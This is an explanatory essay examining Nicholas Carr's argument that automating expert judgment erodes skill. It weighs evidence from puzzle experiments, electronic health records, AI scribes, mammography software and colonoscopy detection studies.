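# Nicholas Carr on deskilling in medicine, architecture and other professions

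## Carr's argument that automating judgment erodes skill

Nicholas Carr is an American writer on technology and culture and a former executive editor of the Harvard Business Review. He argues that software that takes over expert judgment tends to weaken its users' expertise. He made this argument in the Atlantic article *All Can Be Lost* (2013), expanded it into a book, *The Glass Cage* (2014), and gave a short version in the Wall Street Journal article *Automation Makes Us Dumb* (2014).

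Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or of the need for it, when a machine takes over the work that exercised it. Economists first applied the word to factory workers. In the Wall Street Journal, Carr cites James Bright of Harvard Business School, who concluded in 1966 that complex equipment did not need skilled operators, since "the 'skill' can be built into the machine." Carr thinks the same thing is now happening to professionals. Doctors use electronic health records (EHRs), software that stores patients' charts and lets clinicians write notes, order tests and prescribe. They also use clinical decision support, software that prompts, warns, suggests diagnoses or marks suspicious areas on medical images. Architects use computer-aided design (CAD), software for drawing and modelling buildings and other objects.

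Anyone making a claim about such tools has to specify whether it concerns assisted performance (how well a person does a task with the tool) or unaided performance (how well they do it without). A tool can raise assisted performance for years while unaided performance declines, and people may not notice the decline until the tool goes down.

### How a helpful tool could make an expert worse

Carr starts from what automation researchers call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. He quotes the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and a co-author, who wrote in 2010 that automation "does not simply supplant human activity but rather changes it". Even a pencil has this effect. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, the philosopher John Danaher gives the example of doing sums on paper, where a person writes the numbers down and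 applies a procedure to the marks instead of juggling the numbers mentally. The person calculates better with paper than without it, but is now doing a different task.

Carr expects software that analyses and judges to leave experts with a different and poorer task. The expert may become a "high-tech clerk" who enters data, monitors the output and watches for failures. Two bad habits then tend to develop. The first is automation complacency, in which people pay less attention because they trust the machine to handle whatever arises. Carr's everyday example is a writer who proofreads less well because a spell-checker is running. The second is automation bias, in which people give the machine's output more weight than other evidence, including their own observations. For example, a radiologist may skim the parts of a mammogram that the software has left unmarked. Both habits make people work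 less well when they use the software. A more accurate tool would reduce that harm, but it would probably also increase the trust that causes the habits.

Carr argues that people who only watch a machine work lose the skill to do the job unaided, because they stop practising. He draws on Lisanne Bainbridge, an engineering psychologist at University College London, who described the problem in the journal Automatica in 1983. System designers regard human operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operators to look out for trouble. But research going back to the radar operators of the Second World War found that people struggle to keep their attention on a stable display for more than half an hour. Meanwhile the operators' skills, in Bainbridge's words, "deteriorate when they are not used", and even a veteran who does nothing but watch will come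 to act like a novice. Yet the operator must step in when the automation meets something it cannot handle. Designers who automate because they distrust operators therefore end up making them less reliable. As Hendrick summarises her in *AI Brain Fry, Workslop and the Ironies of Automation*, more sophisticated automation makes the human's role more demanding. Carr's opening illustration is the crash of a commuter plane approaching Buffalo in February 2009. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain, suddenly in control, pulled back on the yoke when he should have pushed it forward, causing the stall that killed everyone on board.

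Some technologists draw the opposite conclusion and would remove the human altogether. Carr cites the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, who has suggested that medical software should progress from assisting primary-care doctors to replacing them. Carr answers that no machine is infallible, that complex systems have more ways to fail, and that even a perfect system would operate in an imperfect world. These points are true, but they settle less than he supposes, because whether to keep a human in reserve depends on how often the system fails and whether a person in good practice would do better in those cases than a second machine. The Atlantic essay has no figures on either point.

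### The generation effect and a river-crossing puzzle

Bainbridge explains why skills that people already have decay. To explain why learning takes effort in the first place, Carr turns to the generation effect, a finding from 1970s psychology that people remember and understand what they produce themselves better than what they receive. Danaher illustrates it with word pairs in *Is Automation Making us Stupid?* (2015), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. One group memorises the pair HOT: COLD, while another sees HOT: C___ and has to complete the pair before memorising it. The second group later remembers the missing word significantly better. Later studies extended the result from rote memory to problem solving and conceptual understanding. Carr calls the weaker learning that follows when software does the producing the degeneration effect, which is also the title of a chapter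 in *The Glass Cage*.

Learning word pairs is very different from practising a profession, and Carr partly bridges the gap with an account of expertise. Someone who repeats a task over many years builds up an organised store of knowledge, which lets them spot patterns and react so quickly that it looks like instinct. Much of this is tacit knowledge, know-how gained by practice that its holder cannot fully put into words or rules. A manual cannot pass it on, so if a tool removes the practice, there is no other obvious way to acquire it.

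Carr's evidence that software in particular has this effect is a puzzle experiment by the Dutch cognitive psychologist Christof van Nimwegen. Carr says that players with helpful software progressed faster at first, but players without it then did better and, eight months later, finished almost twice as fast as the assisted group. *The Over-Assisting Interface* (van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf, 2004), the original report, presents more modest results.

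Thirty people aged 19 to 28 solved a disguised form of the puzzle Missionaries and Cannibals nine times on a computer, fifteen using a guided version and fifteen an unguided one. They had to move five blue and five yellow balls from one box to another in a dish that held at most three, and blue balls could never outnumber yellow ones where both were present. The full puzzle takes at least eleven moves, one of them counter-intuitive. The guided version greyed out and disabled the buttons for illegal moves. In the unguided version every button always worked, but an illegal move brought up an error message that the player had to dismiss. Both groups could look up the rules at any time. Carr's phrase "step-by-step guidance" overstates the help given, because the guided version ruled out illegal moves without indicating which legal ones were good.

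The researchers had predicted an early lead for the guided group, but the two groups did not differ significantly in time, steps or the number of puzzles solved, and after about four attempts everybody was fast and efficient. But when the researchers asked about the central rule of the puzzle, all the unguided players picked the right answer, compared with 60% of the guided ones. *Externalization vs. Internalization* (2004), a second report on the same session, reports that after a ten-minute interruption the guided players wandered into dead ends 7.7 times on average and the unguided players 1.5 times. However, the overall difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

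Eight months later, fourteen of the thirty, seven from each group, returned and tried the puzzle again with no rules to consult. Those who had learned without guidance took 432 seconds on average to reach their first solution, compared with 778 for those who had learned with it. Carr's "almost twice as quickly" describes these averages fairly, but the groups were small, the times varied widely, and the difference passes the usual threshold of significance only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. After they had solved the puzzle once, the groups were level again. A task that was new to them, a realistic version of Missionaries and Cannibals that ran in the opposite direction, gave a somewhat firmer result. The unguided players solved it 4.1 times on average, compared with 1.4 for the guided players.

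The error messages are a possible flaw, since a tiresome penalty for mistakes may itself teach people to plan. *The Role of Interface Style in Planning during Problem Solving* (2005), a follow-up with 32 students, removed them, so an illegal click did nothing. Guidance again made no difference to speed or correctness, and the unguided players again knew the rules better, scoring about two out of three on the crucial ones, while the guided players scored about one out of three. The researchers also told half of each group to plan with care and the other half to go as fast as possible. Unguided players wasted fewer moves when told to plan, but the instruction had no visible effect on guided players. This is the series' best support for Carr's mechanism, because it suggests that people with guidance did not plan even when asked to.

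It is unclear how far this result applies to doctors or architects. The players were beginners, so the experiment bears on failure to acquire a skill and cannot show that a practised skill decays. Six written rules also cover everything the puzzle allows, whereas tacit knowledge is what written rules leave out. Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested procedural knowledge as well, by showing players positions from the puzzle and asking whether a given move would help, and the groups scored about the same, at 6.2 and 5.8 out of seven. On the day, guidance had reduced players' ability to state the rule but not their feel for the moves. This is awkward for Carr, because an experiment showing a loss of tacit knowledge would need to find something closer to the opposite. The puzzle experiment does establish that an aid can leave performance unchanged while its users learn less, a loss that would be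 missed if only assisted performance were measured. Carr's closest workplace example is a study of accountants and their audit software.

### Whitehead's case for not thinking

Carr himself quotes the classic statement of the opposing view, by the British mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. Whitehead argued in 1911 that civilization advances as more of its important work can be done without thought. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges in a battle, which are limited in number, need fresh horses, and should be saved for the decisive moment. On this view, handing work to machines would free people for something higher.

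Carr grants that machines, from the lever to the steam loom and the mechanical calculator, have often freed workers for higher-level work. But those machines did distinct, repetitive tasks. Software can now observe, analyse and decide, so a worker who lets it make the decisions may have no higher-level work to move on to.

Danaher lays the dispute out premise by premise. Whitehead's side, adapted to automation, runs roughly as follows:

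1. Mental labour is difficult and finite, and time spent on trivial matters leaves less for important ones.
2. It is good to have the time and the ability to think the important thoughts.
3. So it would be good to spend less mental labour on trivial matters and more on important ones.
4. Automation reduces the mental labour that trivial matters take up.
5. So it would be good to automate more mental operations.

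Whitehead's conclusion rests on the unstated assumption that people will put the effort they save into something more important, but they may be lazy and put it into other trivia. It also assumes that automation will be limited to trivial tasks, when it may take over important thinking too. Carr's own argument, as Danaher reconstructs it, concerns the ability to think higher thoughts, which Whitehead takes for granted. Carr argues that this ability is good, and that using it requires people to engage their minds and generate material from their own resources. Automation reduces the need to engage, so it reduces the ability to think higher thoughts and is therefore bad.

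Carr's argument rests mostly on psychological research, which Danaher accepted on trust, saying he was not well versed in the literature. His summary of the puzzle experiment repeats that the guided group had an early lead. He doubted, however, that the degeneration would necessarily spread beyond the automated task. It might stay confined there, and if that task matters little, people remain free to think about better things. In the river-crossing results, the loss did spread to a second puzzle, but that puzzle had the same underlying structure, so this is limited evidence of wider spread. Danaher's doubt offers the professions limited comfort, because losing skill at a task such as diagnosing patients is serious even if the loss goes no further.

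Danaher's other doubt is more philosophical. Learning a skill means making it automatic, so that an experienced driver hardly thinks about movements a beginner has to think through. Carr's experts owe their speed to this kind of automation, so he can hardly object to thoughtlessness as such. He has to hold that routines in the head are better than routines in a machine, and Danaher asks why, given that some philosophers count a person's tools as part of the person's mind. Bainbridge's practical answer is that people can still use the routines in their heads when the machine stops.

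Danaher also rejects a common dismissal of Carr, which is that Socrates made the same complaint about writing in Plato's *Phaedrus* and now looks silly. We can dismiss Socrates because we know how writing turned out, but we don't yet know how AI assistants will, and one tool's effect on thinking is a poor guide to another's.

Kwame Anthony Appiah, also a philosopher, thinks de-skilling plainly exists but objects to the word as a catchall for very different kinds of loss. Some are harmful, some are trivial, and some are "oddly generative", so that people might welcome them. The psychology Carr relies on doesn't distinguish these losses, because the generation effect would apply equally to long division and to reading an X-ray. Distinguishing them depends on whether the work will require the skill when the tool fails, or requires it every day to judge whether the tool is right.

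### From losing a skill to never having it

The pilots Carr describes had a skill that weakened from disuse, but he also recognised that automation can keep people from developing a skill in the first place. In *How automation could take your skills -- and your job*, he told Computerworld that automation can limit how skilled people become, because those who never practise the fundamentals have no base from which to reach the next level. The Atlantic essay closes with an example from Igloolik, an island in northern Canada, where Inuit hunters have found their way over ice and tundra for some 4,000 years by reading winds, snowdrifts and stars. Younger hunters in particular have adopted satellite navigation, and one who has never learned the older methods can easily get lost if the receiver fails.

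In *The Myth of Automated Learning* (2025), an essay for his newsletter New Cartographies, Carr treats generative AI, which produces text and charts on request, as another automation technology that replaces human labor with machine labor. Students adopted it unusually quickly. Carr cites surveys from 2024 in which nearly 90% of college students and more than half of high-schoolers regularly used chatbots for schoolwork. Teachers worry mostly about cheating, but he considers it a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that the software discourages learning.

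Carr applies the generation effect to homework as well. A student paper has almost no value in itself. Students benefit from reading the sources critically, working out a thesis and finding the words for it, and the paper lets a teacher assess that work. A chatbot lets them produce the paper without doing the work. "A B student can produce A work while turning into a C student," Carr writes in *The Myth of Automated Learning*, meaning that assisted performance rises while unaided performance falls. He offers this as a warning and gives no measurements to support it. If he is right, the usual remedy for professionals who are out of practice will not work for the next generation. A pilot can go back to flying by hand, but a graduate who has relied on a chatbot since the first year has no earlier competence to recover, and may be unable to tell when the machine has made a mistake.

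## How electronic health records change what doctors notice and write

Carr begins his discussion of medicine with a forecast about electronic health records (EHRs). In 2005, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues at the RAND Corporation estimated in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* that widespread use of EHRs could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. They thought savings on that scale were unlikely without related changes to the health system. Their sponsors included Cerner, which sold such systems, and General Electric. David Himmelstein and Steffie Woolhandler replied that vendors had been promoting this hope for decades and that hospitals and clinics had gained little for the money they spent.

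The federal government was hopeful about electronic health records (EHRs). George W. Bush's administration began promoting them in 2004, and in 2009 the HITECH Act, part of Barack Obama's stimulus package, committed about $30 billion to them. A doctor could collect up to $44,000 over five years, according to KevinMD (2012), a website where physicians publish essays. Before the Act, fewer than 10% of hospitals and fewer than 20% of physicians used EHRs. By 2014, 97% of the hospitals that reported had a certified system, according to *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers* (Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen, 2021). Carr calls it a "frenzy of investment", as quoted in *Automation Nation* (2014), Mark Bauerlein's review of *The Glass Cage* for the Washington Examiner.

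### A consultation, from the first question to the note

Carr thinks the software begins to affect a doctor's reasoning as soon as the patient starts talking, because the doctor now has to listen and type at once. He cites an Israeli study in which doctors looked at the screen 25% to 55% of the time. I.M. Matters' *Interacting with the computer screen instead of the patient* (2008) reports that doctors at the Cleveland Clinic looked at the computer for a third of their time in the exam room, and that those most at ease with computers looked at it least. It also describes a 1996 Israeli study in which more time looking at the screen went with longer visits and less dialogue. Elizabeth Toll, a pediatrician and internist at Brown University, told Scientific American that she would start picking the wrong medicine or dose if she didn't give the computer her full attention, and that she often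 felt the patient "slipping into second place".

The evidence on whether patients mind is mixed. Carr cites a Veterans Administration study in which patients and doctors agreed that electronic note-taking made a consultation feel less personal. But Farber and Street's *EHR usage and patient satisfaction*, which measured where doctors looked, found that patients were highly satisfied despite heavy use of the computer, although they tended to be more satisfied when the doctor spent more time looking at them. The sociologist Richard Frankel compared 54 visits to nine clinicians before and after a medical practice put computers in its exam rooms. CIO Insight's *Computers Make Mumbling Doctors Worse, Good Doctors Better* reports that good communicators got better with the computer and poor ones got worse. The practice had put most of the screens in corners, where the wires were easiest to run,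 so clinicians sat with their backs to patients.

The fixed order of fields in an electronic form may not match the order in which a patient tells their story. Beth Lown, a professor at Harvard Medical School, and her student Dayron Rodriguez warned in 2012 that doctors become "screen-driven" when they follow the computer's prompts instead of "the patient's narrative thread". Carr repeated the warning in the Wall Street Journal, adding that such doctors' thinking can narrow and that in the worst cases they may miss important diagnostic signals. In the chapter "White-Collar Computer" of *The Glass Cage*, he predicts that as templates and guidelines grow more elaborate, many doctors may end up as "human sensors" who examine the patient and fill in forms while the computer leads on diagnosis and treatment. This forecast is about software that suggests diagnoses, and an ordinary EHR form does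 much less. Carr's argument also leaves out the benefit of a fixed list of questions, which reminds doctors to ask what they would otherwise forget when absorbed in a patient's story.

The case is stronger for the last step, writing the note. On paper, a doctor had to compose an account of the patient, which meant deciding what mattered. An EHR offers several ways to avoid that work. A template supplies headings and standard findings. A "smart phrase" is a typed word that expands into a paragraph of boilerplate, and the physicians Ober and Applegate (2015) complain that programmers kept adding more when "the shortcuts were the problem". Copying is easier still. In 2008 Pamela Hartzband and Jerome Groopman, two Boston physicians, warned that doctors who paste one another's notes lose the benefit of fresh eyes on the patient (summarised in KevinMD's *Don’t assume electronic records equate to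 patient safety*, 2008).

The assessment, where the doctor states how the patient is doing and why, is the part of the note most at risk. A physician writing for KevinMD (2014) uses it to see how, and whether, trainees are thinking. In the electronic chart it is often just a computer-generated list of problems, or a colleague's assessment from several days earlier that nobody has updated. The physician adds that conscientious senior doctors also write such notes when they have many patients to see in a day. The damage could be greater for trainees, because those who paste an assessment miss the practice of forming one, and the supervisor reading it has no way to know it was pasted.

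Software can also hinder doctors who do want to write their own notes. In *The Doctor vs The Computer*, Danielle Ofri, a New York internist, describes how her system limited the assessment to 1,000 characters. For a patient with diabetes, hypertension, a narrowed aortic valve and other problems, she cut verbs and prepositions but still could not make it fit. The help desk told her that doctors could not go "rambling on forever". Ofri acknowledges that searching online is still better than running around a hospital for a chart stuck in the dermatology clinic.

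Carr later said in *How the Internet “Shallows” Our Minds*, an episode of the podcast The Doctor's Art, that general practitioners also used to pick up specialized knowledge by reading specialists' notes in the chart, and that boilerplate removed the nuance they learned from. This claim is more interesting than the familiar one about eye contact because it concerns knowledge that no course was set up to teach. Carr offers no measurement of the loss, and he says he has not followed EHRs for ten years and hopes the early problems have eased. One of his hosts, a hospital resident, answered that not much had changed. He said residents at his hospital used five record systems from four companies, none of which could exchange information with the others, though nobody he knew wanted to go back to paper.

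### What doctors told Timothy Hoff

The main evidence that electronic health records (EHRs) affect doctors' competence as well as their paperwork comes from Timothy Hoff, a health-management researcher who interviewed 78 US primary-care physicians about EHRs and clinical guidelines. KevinMD (2011) reports that most of them said they were losing valuable information about patients because of how they had adapted to the software. They felt they had to record their clinical reasoning differently to suit it. They also described losing clinical knowledge, confidence in making decisions and patients' trust, and stereotyping patients more.

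*Study*, a Becker's Hospital Review news report on the interviews, gives the clearest example of the adaptation. Doctors would copy the notes from one visit into the records of other patients with similar problems. This can lead to stereotyping. If the note on a second patient with back pain starts as a copy of the first patient's, the doctor must add whatever makes the second case different, and a doctor in a hurry may not.

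Hoff's 78 long interviews are reasonable evidence that doctors experience EHRs this way, and doctors are well placed to know what they leave out of a note. It is harder for them to judge whether their own clinical knowledge has declined, and Hoff did not test them, with or without the software. He also asked about guidelines as well as EHRs, so some of the deskilling they reported may have come from the guidelines. Lown and Rodriguez offer a plausible argument about how a screen shapes a conversation, but neither they nor Hoff measured diagnostic skill, so Carr's step from poorer notes to poorer doctors remains an inference. The generation effect gives it some support, since a doctor who composes a note should remember and understand the case better than one who pastes it. Carr cites no study that has tested this with doctors and notes.

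### Costs and outcomes

In *Are we becoming too reliant on computers?* (Guardian, 2015), Carr made the bolder claim that recent studies show digital record-keeping and diagnostic systems "tend to inflate healthcare costs, while making no measurable difference" to patient outcomes. A review by Bronsoler and colleagues provides a fairly direct check on this claim. They looked through 975 papers on health information technology, which includes EHRs, electronic ordering and decision support, and summarised 65 in detail.

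Carr was too pessimistic about outcomes. In a 2018 medical review of 37 papers, 30 found significant benefits, seven found no significant effect and none found harm. In a 2011 review, which Carr could have consulted, 60% of the papers found significant benefits and 10% found significant harm. But many of these papers only compare hospitals with and without the technology, and those with it may be better hospitals anyway.

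Economists mostly follow the same hospitals before and after adoption, which removes part of that problem, and they find smaller effects. Leila Agha's study of Medicare claims from 1998 to 2005 found no average effect on deaths or readmissions, much as Carr says. Another group found benefits for the sickest patients with pneumonia and heart failure, and credited better information management more than decision support. A study of claims from 2008 to 2013 found that extra EHR features reduced deaths, but only after several years. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, who studied births in US hospitals, estimated that a 10% increase in EHR adoption cut newborn deaths by 3%. So EHRs may help some patients early on, and more of them later, even if the average effect in the early years is near zero.

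The evidence supports Carr better on costs. Agha found that medical spending on patients in the year after a hospital stay began to rise once the hospital adopted the technology, and was 4% higher after four years. A study of hospitals' own operating costs found a large increase immediately after adoption, which then shrank. RAND reported in 2013 that the savings it had predicted had not materialised, partly because providers did not share information. Bronsoler and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the technology lowers costs modestly, but the spending studies they review are more mixed. By 2019 the federal government had spent $36 billion, and KFF Health News, after an investigation with Fortune that drew on more than 100 interviews, judged that the country had gained little from it.

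None of these results establishes whether doctors are losing skill. A death rate measures how well doctors perform with the system's help, and a hospital whose doctors wrote thoughtless notes could still save lives because its system kept prescriptions from being lost or misdirected. But if EHRs keep some very sick patients alive, that benefit has to be weighed against the loss of craft in note-writing that Carr complains about.

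### Billing rules and bad design

Many physicians agree with Carr's description of the notes but not with his explanation. American insurers pay according to the complexity of the diagnosis, how much of the patient's history the doctor records and how many organs the doctor examines, so a long note full of normal findings earns more than a short, focused one. The National Academy of Medicine's *Care-Centered Clinical Documentation in the Digital Environment* argues that payers' demands encourage boilerplate, templates and check boxes that serve billing but may have little clinical value.

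One study in the review by Bronsoler and colleagues supports this. After hospitals in four states introduced electronic ordering, their records described sicker patients, but only in hospitals outside a Medicare programme that audits inflated bills. Both groups used the same kind of software, and the difference was whether anyone was checking the claims.

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, gives the fullest insider's account in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). He thinks the technology has made care safer on the whole but has also created new hazards. He opens his chapter *Unanticipated Consequences* by reporting that emergency physicians spent 44% of their time entering data and clicked up to 4,000 times in a ten-hour shift. But in *The Note* he questions whether computers alone disrupted the relationship between doctor and patient. The physician Patricia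 Salber explains in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that he blames software built without enough attention to its users. In *The Productivity Paradox* he stresses that hospitals have to redesign the work around a new system before they see its benefits.

Billing explains the boilerplate better than it explains the divided attention. The government-run Veterans Administration does not depend on charging for each service, yet its doctors and patients still found that typing made visits less personal. Poor design could explain both problems, and a badly placed screen or a badly built form can be fixed. Carr could reply that a doctor who pastes a paragraph gets no practice in writing one, whoever is to blame for the pasting. That seems right, but if payment rules and poor design cause most of the pasting, then the loss of skill comes from a particular way of buying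 and building EHRs, and doctors could keep the software and get the practice back.

### When software drafts the note

Hospitals have long known that they can free doctors from typing by paying someone else to do it. ACSH's *Pixels Over People* describes a two-year pilot in which the Veterans Administration tried human scribes at 12 of its centers. AI scribes do the same job more cheaply. A microphone records the visit, software turns the speech into text, and a language model drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign.

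Randomised trials of AI scribes so far show moderate benefits. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two commercial scribes or to their usual methods for two months. One product cut the time spent on notes by about 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no significant difference. Physicians also reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors. In a smaller trial with 66 practitioners, Afshar and colleagues (2025) found that an AI scribe reduced exhaustion and disengagement from other people.

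These results concern time and well-being, whereas Carr worries about what doctors notice and write. An AI scribe largely resolves his first complaint, because a doctor who doesn't have to type can look at the patient and follow the story in the order the patient tells it. The scribe also drafts the note from the patient's own visit, so it should be less generic than a paragraph pasted from someone else's chart. For a doctor who had already stopped composing notes, the scribe may be a clear improvement.

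Carr's complaint about composing applies even more strongly to scribe software, which can draft the assessment that templates still left to the doctor. The doctor's remaining task is to check a fluent text against a memory of the conversation, and this kind of monitoring invites automation complacency. Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing on the page marks where the missing information should be. A senior doctor has years of experience writing assessments, but a resident who has used a scribe since the first week of training does not. A trial could test whether that matters by having some residents write their own assessments and others edit drafts, then asking both groups to reason through new cases without the scribe.

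## Diagnostic software and the doctor's own judgment

Software that reads medical images goes further than an electronic chart because it interprets what the doctor is looking at and marks possible problems. Carr granted that such software usually helps with mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, but he worried that a radiologist who skims the unmarked areas may miss an early tumor.

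### Mammograms the software left unmarked

Carr named no study in the Atlantic, but his example closely matches an experiment from a decade earlier. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how readers behave when the software is wrong. An earlier evaluation had found that the program they used, R2 ImageChecker, caught about 90% of cancers, but it also placed an average of two marks per patient, so most marks were false alarms. Twenty British film readers, all active in breast screening, judged the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and could see the program's marks as they did so. The researchers had chosen cases so that the program failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, marking the wrong place in 11 and nothing in nine.

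The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. To find out whether the cases were just hard, the researchers showed the same films without marks to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%. The gap was widest for the cancers the program had left unmarked, on which readers made the right decision 21% of the time with the software and 46% without it. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on film, but when they were left out, the figures were still 33% and 54%.

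Alberdi and colleagues thought that readers had probably paid less attention to the unmarked films, as Carr supposes, but they also suggested that a reader may notice something doubtful, see that the program has not marked it, and decide that it is harmless. This inference is reasonable, because when a program marks so much, the absence of a mark gives some reassurance.

The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers thought of the unaided group only after seeing the first results, so they could not assign readers at random. Half the cases were cancers, and the software missed two-thirds of them, rates that no clinic would have. In the larger trial that preceded the experiment, with 50 readers and 180 cases, the marks made no significant difference to average accuracy.

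R2 ImageChecker belongs to an earlier generation of software, but newer AI has a similar effect. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test by Adnan Taib of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, who also used 60 mammograms. In the 14 cases where the AI missed the cancer, radiologists working without it caught 71% and those working with it caught 39%. Those using the AI also fixed their eyes on fewer points per second (0.44 against 0.47), which fits Carr's account, though the difference is small. When the AI flagged something harmless, however, radiologists using it were better at clearing the patient than those working alone. They seem to have been sceptical when the AI flagged something but to have trusted it too much when it flagged nothing.

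In the Guardian in 2015, Carr went further, writing that studies had documented signs of deskilling among radiologists. Neither of these experiments supports that claim, because they measured automation bias, which affects people while they are using the tool. The radiologists who worked without AI could still find most of the cancers. Eleven of Alberdi's 19 unaided readers had used the program in the earlier trial, yet the unaided group did better than the readers who saw its marks.

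### The Swedish screening trial

Test sets full of machine errors can show how a reader goes wrong, but not how often this happens in practice. The best evidence on ordinary screening comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, whose full results Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Topol, in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I*, says the trial compared two radiologists with a single radiologist supported by AI. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

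These results are compatible with Taib's, because a tool that misleads its users badly when it fails can still save lives overall if it seldom fails. Suppose an AI misses ten of every 100 cancers, and radiologists who rely on it miss about three of those ten that they would otherwise have caught. They then need to catch only three or four more of the other 90 to find more cancers in total than they would without the AI.

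The Swedish trial measured how radiologists performed with AI but did not test them again without it afterwards, so it did not test Carr's claim about unaided skill. According to a January 2026 report by ecancer, interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. This saves a screening service a lot of work, but it also gives radiologists much less practice, which might erode their skill.

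### Colonoscopy without the AI

Testing Carr's claim requires doctors who use AI and then work without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied such a group in Poland in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a flexible camera, looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of procedures in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, because a higher share is associated with a lower risk of bowel cancer later. Four Polish centers had introduced software that flags adenomas as they appear in the video. As Lenharo explains in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), the doctors had the software on some days and not on others, so the researchers could examine the procedures they did without it.

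*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the detailed figures. Nineteen experienced endoscopists performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, 795 in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). This means that in every 1,000 later procedures, about 60 patients went home with an adenoma that the same doctors would probably have found a few months earlier, though the true number could be as low as 16 or as high as 105. Most adenomas never become cancer, so the number of these patients who would develop it is much smaller.

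The comparison was not randomised. Detection may have been falling anyway, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and the season may have mattered. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between the procedures, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. They also studied one AI system in one country for a short time.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any knowledge. Each had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies and probably had not forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. Other researchers have found that endoscopists' eyes travel a shorter distance over the screen when detection software is running, and a doctor who kept that habit with the software off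 would search less of the bowel. This looks more like complacency that continues after the software is turned off than like the slow decay Bainbridge described. The patient is no better off either way, but a lapse in attention should be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

A Norwegian trial supports the more hopeful reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. This trial instead measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, and none of these differences was statistically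 significant.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies tested different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had given it up, so the harm may fade once doctors stop using the tool. But hospitals install AI to keep using it, so a doctor whose software fails will have been using it until then, like the Polish doctors.

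The Norwegian result also offers limited reassurance. The AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors' results even while they were using it, and people are unlikely to become dependent on a tool that does not help them. The 95% interval for the experienced group is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps after the AI than before it, five found more and two were unchanged. The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so improvement from another year of practice could have hidden a small loss.

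A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve. Pedersen and colleagues warn that three years of ordinary learning could account for this. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter to the journal Endoscopy, describes a more troubling pattern in the same data. Doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas than doctors working with it, and they found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Because the study was observational, the patients examined without AI may have been sicker, although the letter describes the groups as well matched. If the letter is right, the problem is how doctors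 perform while using the software, and a rising adenoma count would hide it.

One study found a worrying decline in doctors' unaided performance and two found no decline, but none of the three randomised doctors to use AI or work without it. The Polish result is strong enough to take seriously but not to treat as settled, and there is still no good evidence that any loss persists after the AI is taken away.

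### Trainees who start with the AI

An experienced endoscopist who has become careless can probably recover, but a trainee who has always had the software may never learn to see adenomas unaided. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes how this could happen. Trainees normally learn by exploring the bowel and discovering for themselves which subtle changes in its lining matter. If the software points these out, trainees may follow its prompts and develop weaker visual recognition. This applies the generation effect to colonoscopy, and so far it is a concern rather than a measured result.

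The results for the seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial come closest to a test. With AI, the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. Pedersen and colleagues expected the improvement to last after the AI was removed. The rate without it was then 36.3%, but the patients in that phase were older and more of them had symptoms. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the rate was almost the same as at the start. The doctors had apparently learned nothing lasting about finding polyps from months of having the AI point them out.

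Assisted performance rose and unaided performance stayed the same, roughly as Carr would predict. But each of these doctors had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, and they started the trial with a higher detection rate than their experienced colleagues, so this is not a failure to acquire the skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually. To test Carr's fear properly, researchers would need to follow doctors who use AI from the first colonoscopy they perform.

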